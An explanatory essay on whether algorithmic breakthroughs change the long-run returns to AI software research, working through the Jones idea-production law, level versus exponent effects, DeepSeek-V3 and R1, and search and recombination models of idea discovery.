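# Do algorithmic breakthroughs change the long-run returns to AI research?

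## What are returns to research, and what could a breakthrough change?

Returns to research are the technical progress a field gets for the effort it puts in. In artificial intelligence, the phrase usually refers to progress in software, meaning better algorithms and training data, which let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing power. Economists who model this mostly assume that improvements get harder to find as the field advances, and one exponent in their equations sets how fast the difficulty rises. A breakthrough might change that exponent, or it might push the field forward once and leave the difficulty rising as before.

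In April 2026, Meta released a model named Muse Spark. Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it had spent nine months rebuilding its training methods and could now match its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power. This is Meta's own estimate, based on a curve fitted to a series of small models. If it is right, the next tenfold saving could still take far more staff to find, because the easy ideas have been used up. It could also take less work, because the new methods have opened up a lot of easy follow-up research, or it could take about as much work as this one did. Meta's figure is consistent with all three outcomes because it measures only the computing power needed to train a model, and the outcomes differ in the research effort needed to find the next improvement.

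### Counting progress in compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. More compute produces better models, and the improvement is regular enough to plot as a curve. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, illustrates this with round numbers: a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. An innovation that halves the cost shifts the curve, so that 40% now costs $5 million and 60% costs $50 million. Amodei writes that leading companies frequently find innovations that cut the cost by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. The companies spend the savings on training smarter models.

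Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute needed to match the training error of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Better data also reduces the compute needed, and a writer for Gradient Updates, a newsletter in which staff of the research organisation Epoch AI give their own views, thinks data may account for much of the reduction. The broader term "software level", written A, therefore covers both algorithms and data, relative to a starting date.

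The same writer's personal best guess is that the software level has recently grown about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The interval is very wide, but on the central guess Meta's gain is close to an ordinary year's progress. Here, "breakthrough" therefore means only an innovation, or a closely linked set of them, whose gain is large compared with a typical year's improvements.

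Effective compute is the software level multiplied by training compute. A training run of 10^25 FLOP with software ten times better than at the starting date counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, because a developer with the old software would have needed 10^26 FLOP to get the same model. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, expresses A in effective FLOP per FLOP.

The matching measure for a single innovation is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the innovation cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how to estimate it from published results, by finding a smaller model with the innovation that outperforms a larger model without it and comparing their training compute. If the smaller model took 10^22 FLOP to train and the larger one took 5 × 10^22,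 the gain is at least five, because the smaller model did better than the larger one instead of only matching it.

A single multiplier can mislead, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) replaces it with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. When f changes with C, the innovation is scale-dependent, and "a fivefold gain" means little without the amount of compute at which it holds.

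### The Jones law

The usual way to connect the software level with research comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies. Others have since applied it to computer chips, farming and medicine. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* it reads:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of the software level, such as 50% a year. The right-hand side contains the factors that determine it.

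E is research input, the effort spent per year on improving AI software, which can be measured in researchers, money or compute for experiments. The crowding exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when more research happens at once. Doubling E multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, so progress is twice as fast with λ = 1 but only 1.41 times as fast with λ = 0.5, because teams working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

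The difficulty exponent β matters most here. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate from a given research effort by 2^(−β). With β = 0, the same team could deliver the same percentage improvement every year forever. With β = 1, the team's growth rate halves each time the software level doubles. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) illustrates the exponent with computer chips. The density of transistors grew at a stable 35% a year for decades, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times the research effort it had in the early 1970s. That corresponds to a β of about 0.2, so even a small exponent can greatly increase the effort required when A grows a millionfold.

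The remaining term, θ, is research productivity, a constant that scales how much progress a given effort yields at a given software level. If θ doubles and nothing else changes, the same researchers working on the same software make progress twice as fast.

Some papers multiply both sides by A and write the same law as dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · E^λ. The sign of the exponent on A can confuse readers. When β is between 0 and 1, 1 − β is positive, so past progress makes absolute steps in A easier even though it makes percentage steps harder. Jones has used both versions.

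The law only makes sense for some measures of A. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recommend it where steady exponential growth in research should eventually produce steady exponential growth in A. Compute savings fit this condition because they multiply, but test scores do not because they stop at 100%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that models of this kind measure research in units of efficiency and so do not clearly separate efficiency from capability. An AI system that does the same work for a tenth of the price differs from one that does work no earlier system could. The objection is weaker for training costs, since a developer can spend the savings on a more capable model, but more serious when AI systems themselves supply the research input.

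### The returns exponent

Suppose research input, E, keeps rising while the software level, A, grows at a constant rate. The extra effort must then exactly offset the extra difficulty, so E^λ must rise in proportion to A^β. This means A rises in proportion to E^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β is the returns exponent, r, which is the long-run percentage rise in the software level for each one percent rise in research input.

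| Returns exponent r | Doubling research input eventually multiplies the software level by | Long-run software growth if research input grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 20% a year |
| 1 | 2 | 40% a year |
| 2 | 4 | 80% a year |

The effect in the middle column takes time to arrive. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 2, so that r = 0.5, and a field permanently doubles its research input compared with what it had planned. Progress is twice as fast at first, but difficulty rises with the square of the software level A. Once A reaches 1.41 times its planned level, research is twice as difficult as it would have been (1.41² = 2), which cancels the doubled input. Growth is then back to its old rate, but A stays at 1.41 times its planned level.

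Gradient Updates defines the same parameter, r, in terms of cumulative research. If doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. The two definitions agree when research input grows at a constant percentage rate, because total past research then grows at the same rate as current research. Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1 and have wide error bars.

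The right-hand column of the table follows from a short derivation. Suppose research input E grows at a constant rate n, and let g be the growth rate of software A. By the Jones law, g = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ. Growth in E raises g at a proportional rate of λn, while growth in A lowers it at a proportional rate of βg, so g changes at a net proportional rate of λn − βg. It falls when it is above (λ/β)·n and rises when it is below, so it settles at g = (λ/β)·n, which is r·n.

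For example, if λ = β = 1 and n is 40% a year, a field whose software is growing at 60% a year slows towards 40%, with the growth rate at first falling by a fifth of its value per year. A field growing at 20% a year speeds up towards 40%.

The long-run growth rate, r·n, does not depend on θ or the current level of A, so it changes only if r or n (the growth rate of research input) changes. In Jones's models of whole economies, population growth ultimately determines n, because the share of people who do research cannot rise forever. If research input stops growing, the software level keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

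### What a breakthrough could change

The simplest possibility is that a breakthrough raises the software level, A, and leaves the constants in the law unchanged. For example, a new method might multiply A by ten. Meta's claim, taken literally, describes a change in A. Economists would call this a level effect, meaning a one-time change in the level of progress that leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged.

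A breakthrough might instead raise θ. Examples would be a tool that lets researchers run each experiment in half the time, or an architecture so simple that people can modify it without breaking it. The software level would not change immediately, but the same effort would then produce faster progress. In the first few years, people could easily mistake this for a change in the exponents.

A real change in the exponents would have a larger long-run effect. New methods would lower β if they made difficulty rise more slowly with each improvement, and raise λ if they let more teams work in parallel without duplicating one another. Either change raises r. If β drops from 1 to 0.8 with λ at 1, r rises from 1 to 1.25, and a field whose research input grows at 40% a year eventually has software growth of 50% a year instead of 40%. The extra ten points a year are small next to a tenfold jump, but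 they compound for as long as the new exponent lasts.

There may also be an upper limit on A, a level of software that no research could improve. The Jones law has no such limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adds one in a model of AI systems that improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips. The returns exponent, counting only the contribution of cognitive labour, falls by a fixed amount each time the software level doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. Forethought puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the point at which AI can fully automate AI research, but acknowledges that this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

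Six orders of magnitude are about twenty doublings. If the returns exponent r starts at 1, it falls to 0.5 after ten of them. If a breakthrough at the start raises the ceiling to forty doublings, r is still 0.75 after ten. A discovery that changed only the ceiling would therefore show up years later, as a smaller decline in r than expected.

The last candidate is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast a model's error falls as training compute grows under a given algorithm. It is a parameter of the model performance curve and does not appear in the Jones law.

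One discovery could do several of these things at once. Amodei describes how developers turned in 2024 to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make models reason at length before they answer. Developers were spending so little on this new stage that raising the amount from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. A jump in A, a higher θ or a lower β could each produce such fast early progress, and a year or two of results would look much the same in each case.

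### Two numbers that look like the returns exponent

People often confuse the scaling exponent with the returns exponent, partly because both describe "returns". The move from LSTMs, a standard type of neural network for language before 2017, to Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, illustrates the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's error fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage widened with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At 2017 compute levels, the gap was about 77-fold.

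That is evidence of a changed scaling exponent, but the experiment does not include research input. Suppose that in both the LSTM and Transformer years, each doubling of the software level took twice as much research as the doubling before. Then β is 1 in both periods and, if λ is also unchanged, r is the same no matter how much steeper the Transformer's curve is. A steeper curve can still distort an estimate of r, because the measured software level then rises whenever developers train larger models, even if nobody has discovered anything new.

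Scaling exponents and returns exponents also typically differ greatly in size. Gundlach and colleagues report a scaling exponent of 0.093, which means that ten times the compute cuts the error that more compute can remove by about a fifth. With a returns exponent of 0.093, doubling research input would raise the software level by 7% in the long run.

The letter r also means different things in different papers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses it for 1 + λ − β, the power on A in his growth equation once AI systems supply all the research labour. With λ = 1 and β = 2, the returns exponent λ/β is 0.5 and Ord's r is 0. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the returns exponent is 2 and Ord's r is 1.5. Both quantities are above 1 when λ > β, equal to 1 when λ = β, and below 1 when λ < β, but using one paper's value of r in another paper's formula will usually give the wrong growth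 rate.

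## What does a one-off drop in training cost do if the exponent stays the same?

Suppose human researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, and the difficulty of finding further improvements keeps rising as steeply as before. The long-run growth rate does not change. But ten years later, software could be ten times better than it would have been without the discovery, or only slightly better, depending on how the discovery affects improvements that nobody has made yet.

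### Research as a running total

The Jones law gives the growth rate of software at one moment. To get the level, Erdil and colleagues multiply both sides by A^β:

A^(β−1) · dA/dt = θ · E^λ

The left-hand side is the rate at which A^β rises, divided by β. Adding this up over time from a starting level A₀ gives:

A^β = A₀^β + βθ ∫E^λ dt

A^β therefore works as a running total of research, discounted for duplicated effort. A given year of research adds the same amount to the total however advanced the field is, but it raises A by a smaller percentage in a more advanced field. With β = 0.75, raising A tenfold requires a total 5.6 times as large (10^0.75).

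The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any published estimate. Let λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, so that r = 0.8. Research input doubles every year, and software is already improving at its long-run rate of 1.74-fold a year (2^0.8). Let A equal 1 on the day of the breakthrough. Without the breakthrough, A would reach 256 ten years later.

### Ideas brought forward

Researchers might have reached the new method anyway, through a series of smaller steps. In that case, the breakthrough takes A from 1 to 10 and uses up the improvements in between. Further progress is now as hard as it normally is at level 10, but the field still has the staff and budget it had at level 1. The running total has jumped from 1 to 5.6, and the growth rate drops by a factor of 5.6. Software improves by about 12% over the next year instead of 74%.

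Growth recovers as research input rises. The breakthrough added 4.6 to the running total once, while ordinary research adds more every year and has added 63 by the end of year ten. The tenfold lead shrinks to 4.4-fold after two years, 1.8-fold after five and 1.1-fold after ten, when A is 281 instead of 256. The breakthrough initially puts the field about four years ahead of schedule, but after ten years it is only about two months ahead.

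The lead fades this fast because research input keeps doubling. If input had stopped growing on the day of the breakthrough, the lead after ten years would still be 2.3-fold.

### A windfall

Alternatively, the gain could be one that ordinary research would never have produced, and could leave the remaining improvements as easy to find as before. We can write this as A = M · S, where S is the software level built up by ordinary research and M is a multiplier that steps from 1 to 10. S follows the Jones law by itself, so the step doesn't affect it. Software keeps growing at 74% a year, and A stays ten times higher than it would have been without the step.

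In the original form of the law, which has no M, a windfall is a tenfold jump in A combined with a 5.6-fold rise in research productivity, θ. The rise in θ exactly cancels the difficulty added by the higher A. This condition is hard to meet, and a breakthrough that only partly met it would leave a lead that shrinks for a while.

Computer chess may be an example. Erdil and colleagues point out that the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, jumped visibly in 2020, when its developers introduced neural-network methods. Those methods came largely from outside chess programming, so the developers may still have had most of their own list of improvements left to try. But one of the statistical models that Erdil and colleagues propose for such data adds each jump to A^β. That treats the jump as research done early, and so assumes a slowdown afterwards, whether or not one occurred.

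### More productive research

A breakthrough could also raise research productivity, θ, without immediately changing A. If θ rises k-fold, each later year of research adds k times as much to the running total. The total eventually becomes k times as large as it would have been, and A ends up k^(1/β) times as high. Jones's formula for the level of ideas in steady growth implies the same result.

In the example, doubling θ makes software improve 2.6-fold in the first year instead of 1.74-fold. But researchers then reach the harder improvements sooner, so growth gradually falls back to 74% a year. The lead over software without the doubling settles at 2.5-fold (2^(1/0.75)). A permanent tenfold lead would require θ to rise 5.6-fold.

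Jones makes a similar point about education. Suppose each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive and every researcher gets 20 years of it. This makes research more productive by a constant amount, which raises the level of technology but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate.

| Years after the breakthrough | Lead if a tenfold jump brings ideas forward | Lead if a tenfold jump is a windfall | Lead if research productivity doubles |
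|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 2.5 |

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a language model named V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the full training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* estimates that V3 took about a tenth of the compute of comparable models and performed at least as well as Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta.

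V3's reported training cost is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported figure. It concludes that V3 still follows earlier scaling laws. But the formulas predict cost and reveal little about performance, so they cannot show how much V3 gained over older methods at the same compute.

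DeepSeek's figure also excludes the cost of earlier research and of ablation experiments, in which researchers remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. The V3 run used 2,048 chips, but Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that the company had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. The effort that went into finding V3's methods is what matters for the returns exponent, and nobody outside the company knows how large it was.

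Whether V3 was a jump depends on how fast costs were already falling. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, falls threefold a year, so a tenfold saving takes about two years. Amodei's guess of fourfold a year would shorten that to 20 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall for models that catch up with an existing level of capability, with later training stages included, so a tenfold saving takes seven to ten months.

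Amodei compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and finished training 9 to 12 months before he wrote. On a fourfold yearly trend, he would have expected a model of the same quality to cost three to four times less. He judges V3 to be weaker by about a factor of two in compute, so a model of its quality should have cost about eight times less than Sonnet. V3's cost was no lower than that, and he calls the model "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve."

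Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend US export controls on chips, which V3 had led many people to question. His fourfold trend is also a guess, but his conclusion holds up fairly well if the trend is slower. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, which is roughly what we would expect from a threefold yearly trend after including his allowance for quality. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a more basic objection, rejecting the exponential trends of both Epoch AI and Amodei. Its author wrote the post quickly and claims no expertise, but if training efficiency normally improves much more slowly, V3 looks less ordinary.

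The methods look more like ideas that would have been found later anyway than like an unexpected gain. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. It also compresses the data it stores about earlier text. DeepSeek had already tested both designs in its previous model, V2. For V3, it trained with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones and arranged the work so that chips exchange data while they compute.

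Some of these savings have clear limits. DeepSeek reports that nearly all communication now overlaps with computation, so more overlap would save little. A developer who has gone from 16 bits to 8 has fewer bits left to remove. Further savings have to come from somewhere else, and finding them may well take more work.

Amodei expected US and Chinese developers to adopt whichever of DeepSeek's methods they had not already found, and he thought US companies were making similar savings on their own. If so, V3's large jump for DeepSeek was only a small one for the field. The Jones law as set out here describes the field, so a company does not raise A by catching up with methods its rivals already have.

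### Shifting the curve and shifting the paradigm

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It attracted far more attention than V3 had, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation, and he distinguished two kinds of progress to explain why.

V3 shifted the cost curve through better engineering of an existing type of model. A paradigm shift changes what developers scale up, or adds something new to scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pre-training on internet text, and in 2024 they added reinforcement learning. R1 is V3 with reinforcement learning added, and Amodei regards it as essentially a replication of o1, which OpenAI had released in preview a few months earlier.

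In the equations, V3's saving is a rise in A, but R1 is harder to classify. According to estimates compiled by a writer for Epoch AI's newsletter, early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on two benchmarks of science and mathematics questions. Some of that gain came from better software, but much of the rapid progress that followed came from developers spending more on the new stage, and extra training compute is not part of A. Amodei thought that adding the second stage to V3 had probably cost very little, and that several companies could do the same for a short time, until everyone had moved further up the new curve.

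Anyone who sees only this early burst could wrongly attribute gains from a larger budget to research productivity. Whether a new paradigm can also make difficulty rise more slowly is a separate question about the exponent.

Some evidence suggests that Amodei understated the research value of DeepSeek's work. A reader's comment in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong forum discussion of his essay, quotes the ARC-AGI benchmark team calling R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, "significantly more important than R1." DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason without first showing it worked examples. If researchers no longer have to collect such examples for each new kind of task, they can try more ideas with the same staff, and θ rises. The comment does not show that this happened.

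### Do cheaper runs make research more productive?

Even an ordinary cost drop could raise θ, because AI researchers learn by training models. Suppose research depends entirely on experiment compute, and every experiment comes to need a tenth as much compute. The same compute then runs ten times as many experiments. In the worked example, this multiplies θ by 4.0 (10^0.6) and the eventual software level by 6.3 (10^0.8).

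The real effect is probably much smaller, because developing a model also requires paying researchers, and cheaper computing does not reduce that cost. Epoch AI found that staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing several leading models (including experiments), and hardware for 47–67%.

A team from the University of Chicago's XLab reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. This suggests that cheaper training would let more researchers run important experiments. But if experiments are informative only when they are close in size to the best current models, and those models keep growing, useful experiments may not get any cheaper.

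Raising θ to account for cheaper experiments could also count the same benefit twice. If every gain in training efficiency makes experiments cheaper, past progress already reflects that benefit, and so does an estimate of β based on that progress. A breakthrough would raise θ only if it helped research more than ordinary gains of the same size do.

### How spending responds

The example so far has kept research input on its old path, but in practice developers change their budgets when training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets each developer get a better model for the same money. The performance effect gives the richest companies a reason to keep spending.

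DeepSeek was not the first to cut training costs about tenfold. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, and Pilz and colleagues note that the company Mosaic claimed to match it two years later for a tenth of the price. The largest training runs kept getting more expensive anyway. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimate that the cost of these runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Epoch AI puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Growth may have slowed lately. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the record cost rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold a year.

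Spending rose even as costs fell, but these trends do not show that falling costs caused the rise, because investors might have spent more on AI anyway. The causal argument in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* depends on how easily AI can replace other things businesses pay for. If AI can do a worker's job, a lower price for AI moves money from wages to computing, and total spending on AI goes up. But if customers want only a fixed amount of AI, a lower price reduces total spending on it.

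Both outcomes have happened with computing. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of US GDP by 2000 as computing became cheaper, but the share fell after the dot-com crash even though computing kept getting cheaper. According to the article, AI spending will therefore probably keep growing only if AI keeps opening up new uses, above all the automation of labour. V3's main design changes should fit that pattern because, according to the article, they will probably improve models at larger scales than anyone has yet trained. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper and gives less reason to build bigger models.

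Spending more on a final training run adds to research input, E, only to the extent that developers also pay for more researchers and experiments. Company totals combine spending on final runs with spending on research. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, but these totals presumably also include the cost of serving customers.

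In the worked example, a one-time doubling of research input raises the level of software 1.74-fold but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. If the cost drop instead persuades investors to increase research input 2.5-fold every year rather than twofold, software growth rises from 1.74-fold to 2.08-fold a year and stays there as long as the extra investment growth lasts. The returns exponent remains 0.8 throughout, even though progress is faster after the breakthrough.

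Extra spending cannot easily prevent the slowdown that follows when a breakthrough brings ideas forward. To keep software growing at 74% a year straight after the tenfold jump, research input would have to rise 18-fold (10^(1/0.8)) at once. Research input usually doubles each year, so an 18-fold rise would take a little over four years, as long as the progress that the breakthrough skipped would have taken.

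Input growth also has limits. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading companies have expanded their computing faster than the world has, partly by taking a larger share of the total. They cannot do that indefinitely, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If research input went from doubling each year to growing 1.5-fold, software growth in the example would settle at 38% a year instead of 74%, with the returns exponent still at 0.8.

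## How could a breakthrough change the exponent itself?

In the worked example, the returns exponent stays at 0.8 after every kind of breakthrough, but only because the example holds λ and β fixed. The Jones law does not explain why λ and β have the values they do. Economists have proposed explanations, and these suggest what a breakthrough would have to do to change λ or β.

### Research as a search

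Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, treats research as a search through possible techniques. His earlier working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), sets out the steps. Researchers come up with ideas at random, at a steady average rate. Each idea's quality is a draw from a fixed probability distribution. An idea that beats the best technique so far replaces it, and any other idea is worthless. Techniques remain usable forever, so the standard that new ideas must beat keeps rising.

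How quickly progress slows depends on how rare very good ideas are, which is to say on the upper tail of the distribution of idea quality. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds a level x is x^(−α), where α is the tail index. Ideas at least twice as good are half as common when α = 1 and a quarter as common when α = 2. A low α therefore means a heavy tail, with relatively many outstanding ideas.

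After N draws, the best idea is typically one that had about a 1-in-N chance of turning up. Setting A^(−α) equal to 1/N gives A = N^(1/α), or A^α = N. This is the running total of research from the earlier derivation, with α in place of β. If each researcher makes one draw a year, N rises by E each year, and the growth rate is:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = (1/α) · A^(−α) · E

This is the Jones law with λ = 1 and β = α, so the difficulty exponent β equals the tail index α of the pool of ideas. If researchers working in parallel partly repeat one another's draws, N rises by E^λ instead of E, and the returns exponent is λ/α.

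Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that after N draws from almost any distribution, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/N. For example, after N days of temperature readings, the chance that today is the hottest so far is 1/N, whatever the climate. The tail of the distribution determines how much each record improves on the last. With a Pareto tail, the typical record is a fixed percentage better than the one before, while with thinner tails that percentage shrinks with each new record.

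Kortum used this to explain a puzzle in American data. Research employment rose sixfold over four decades, but the number of patents per year and productivity growth both stayed roughly constant. If both are constant, the average patent must raise productivity by a constant percentage. Kortum shows that this requires a Pareto tail.

A single pool with a heavy tail would produce very uneven progress. With α = 0.75, half of all new records would be at least 2.5 times the previous best. Kortum's model avoids this by having many products, each with its own best technique, so a large improvement in one product barely moves the average. AI software also has many parts, such as the architecture, the optimizer and the data, so the tail could still be heavy even though most improvements are small.

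### Better ideas and a heavier tail

Suppose a breakthrough makes every future idea ten times better. Good ideas become more common, but the tail index, α, stays the same. If α = 0.75, the chance that an idea exceeds any given high level rises 5.6-fold (10^0.75), as if researchers were making 5.6 times as many draws. This is a rise in research productivity, θ, which is a level effect. If the breakthrough also improves techniques already in use, that improvement is a windfall, which is also a level effect.

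A breakthrough changes the exponent only if it makes the tail heavier, so that the advantage grows as the field advances.

| Level to beat | Chance per draw, α = 0.75 | Chance if every draw is ten times better | Chance if α falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2% | 18% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.56% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0032% | 0.018% | 0.10% |

The tenfold improvement helps more up to a level of 1,000. Beyond that, the heavier tail helps more, by a growing margin. An observer would therefore have to follow the field through several orders of magnitude to tell the two apart.

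It is also hard to say what would make a tail heavier. Kortum suggests that research successes could create general knowledge that shifts the distribution of undiscovered techniques, although he leaves this out of his model. If the shift improves all ideas by the same percentage, α does not change. New knowledge would lower α only if it improved the best ideas by a larger percentage than the rest.

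### Thin tails

Many familiar distributions have thinner tails than the Pareto. In an exponential distribution, the best of N draws grows only with the logarithm of N. The best of 1,000 draws is about 6.9 times the average draw, and the best of a million is about 13.8 times the average. Doubling the best draw from 6.9 to 13.8 times the average therefore takes a thousand times as many draws, and doubling it again to 27.6 takes a million times as many again.

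In a field like this, the difficulty exponent β rises as the field advances, and the returns exponent falls towards zero. Even if the number of draws grows exponentially, software improves by only a constant absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

In this case a breakthrough can cause a temporary drop in the exponent that looks like a permanent change. Suppose the best idea so far is at 6.9 and a breakthrough makes every future draw ten times better without improving the techniques already in use. The average new idea now beats the old record, and the difficulty exponent drops from 6.9 to 0.69, so research has very high returns. But the exponent climbs again as researchers work through the new ideas. In the long run, software is ten times better than it would have been, but returns still fall towards zero, and only further breakthroughs could prevent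 that.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a set error as fast as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents carried out about 10,000 training runs on one track of the contest in two weeks. Their best result cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. Such a small gain is consistent with a thin-tailed pool of ideas, but the rules let the agents change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initial settings and some other parameters. The pool of ideas outside those limits could still be heavy-tailed.

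METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. This figure measures research effort, but estimating β would require knowing the cost of a 1% improvement at several points in the contest's history.

### Combining old ideas

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, observes that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. He compares research to an agricultural station that develops new plants by crossing existing varieties. The number of possible combinations grows so quickly that it soon stops limiting progress. The limit is then people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

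Jones combines this with Kortum's search model. Each idea is a recipe that includes or leaves out each of k ingredients, so there are 2^k possible recipes. With 20 ingredients there are about a million, and with 30 about a billion. If the quality of each recipe is a draw from an exponential distribution, the quality of the best one grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, which is proportional to k. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the quality of the best recipe, even though the distribution has a thin tail.

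In Jones's model, researchers add ingredients and evaluate the recipes that these make possible. The number of ingredients follows its own version of the Jones law:

dk/dt = constant · E^λ · k^φ

The exponent φ is positive if past work makes new ingredients easier to evaluate and negative if it makes them harder. For tails that fall off like e^(−x^w), the best recipe grows as k^(1/w). The exponential distribution has w = 1, and the normal distribution behaves like w = 2. Substituting A^w for k gives the difficulty exponent:

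β = w · (1 − φ)

For a normal distribution with φ = 0, β is 2. If φ were 0.5, β would be 1 and the returns exponent would double.

Jones's model suggests that a breakthrough such as the Transformer does not raise returns just by giving researchers a new component to combine with everything else. Going from 30 ingredients to 60 increases the number of recipes from a billion to a billion billion, but with an exponential tail the best recipe only becomes twice as good. The head start from the added ingredients also fades, because researchers would eventually have evaluated that many anyway. The exponent changes only if φ rises or the tail gets heavier. A standard architecture might raise φ if it let researchers easily test each new component against all the old ones, and if that advantage grew as components accumulated.

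AI research involves a lot of recombination. METR (2026) sorted the NanoGPT speedrun records by where the main idea came from. The Muon optimizer was invented in the speedrun itself, but other records came from adapting a pattern of connections from an older image-processing network or importing a published software library for the attention step. The sorting doesn't show whether each new idea made the next one easier to find.

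Jones also uses patent counts to compare his model with Kortum's. Kortum noted that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 the figure was 186,000, or 390,000 with foreign inventors included. In Kortum's model, an increase like this should have raised economic growth eightfold, which did not happen. In Jones's model, new ideas are small improvements, so steady growth requires more and more of them. Changes in patent law might explain part of the increase, but academic publications have also multiplied, and Jones cautiously concludes that thin tails fit the evidence better.

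The recipe model has its own weaknesses. It treats each recipe as an independent draw, although recipes that share most of their ingredients probably perform alike. It also requires researchers to evaluate an astronomical number of recipes. Jones replies that they can dismiss most bad combinations at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves. Finally, the result depends heavily on the tail of the distribution that recipes are drawn from. With a lognormal distribution, whose tail is only slightly heavier than those above, the growth rate rises without limit.

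*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models the choice of hypotheses as prediction over such a space of combinations, with AI replacing theory and intuition as the guide. Better predictions let researchers skip more of the bad recipes. A new prediction tool that eliminates the same share of wasted tests at every stage raises θ. A tool lowers β only if the share it eliminates keeps growing as the space gets larger.

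### Dividing the work

The returns exponent also depends on the crowding exponent, λ. A better way of sharing results might cut wasted effort by the same fraction in a field of any size, which again would raise only θ. A method that helps large fields more than small ones raises λ. If λ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, doubling the research input multiplies the rate of progress by 1.87 instead of 1.52.

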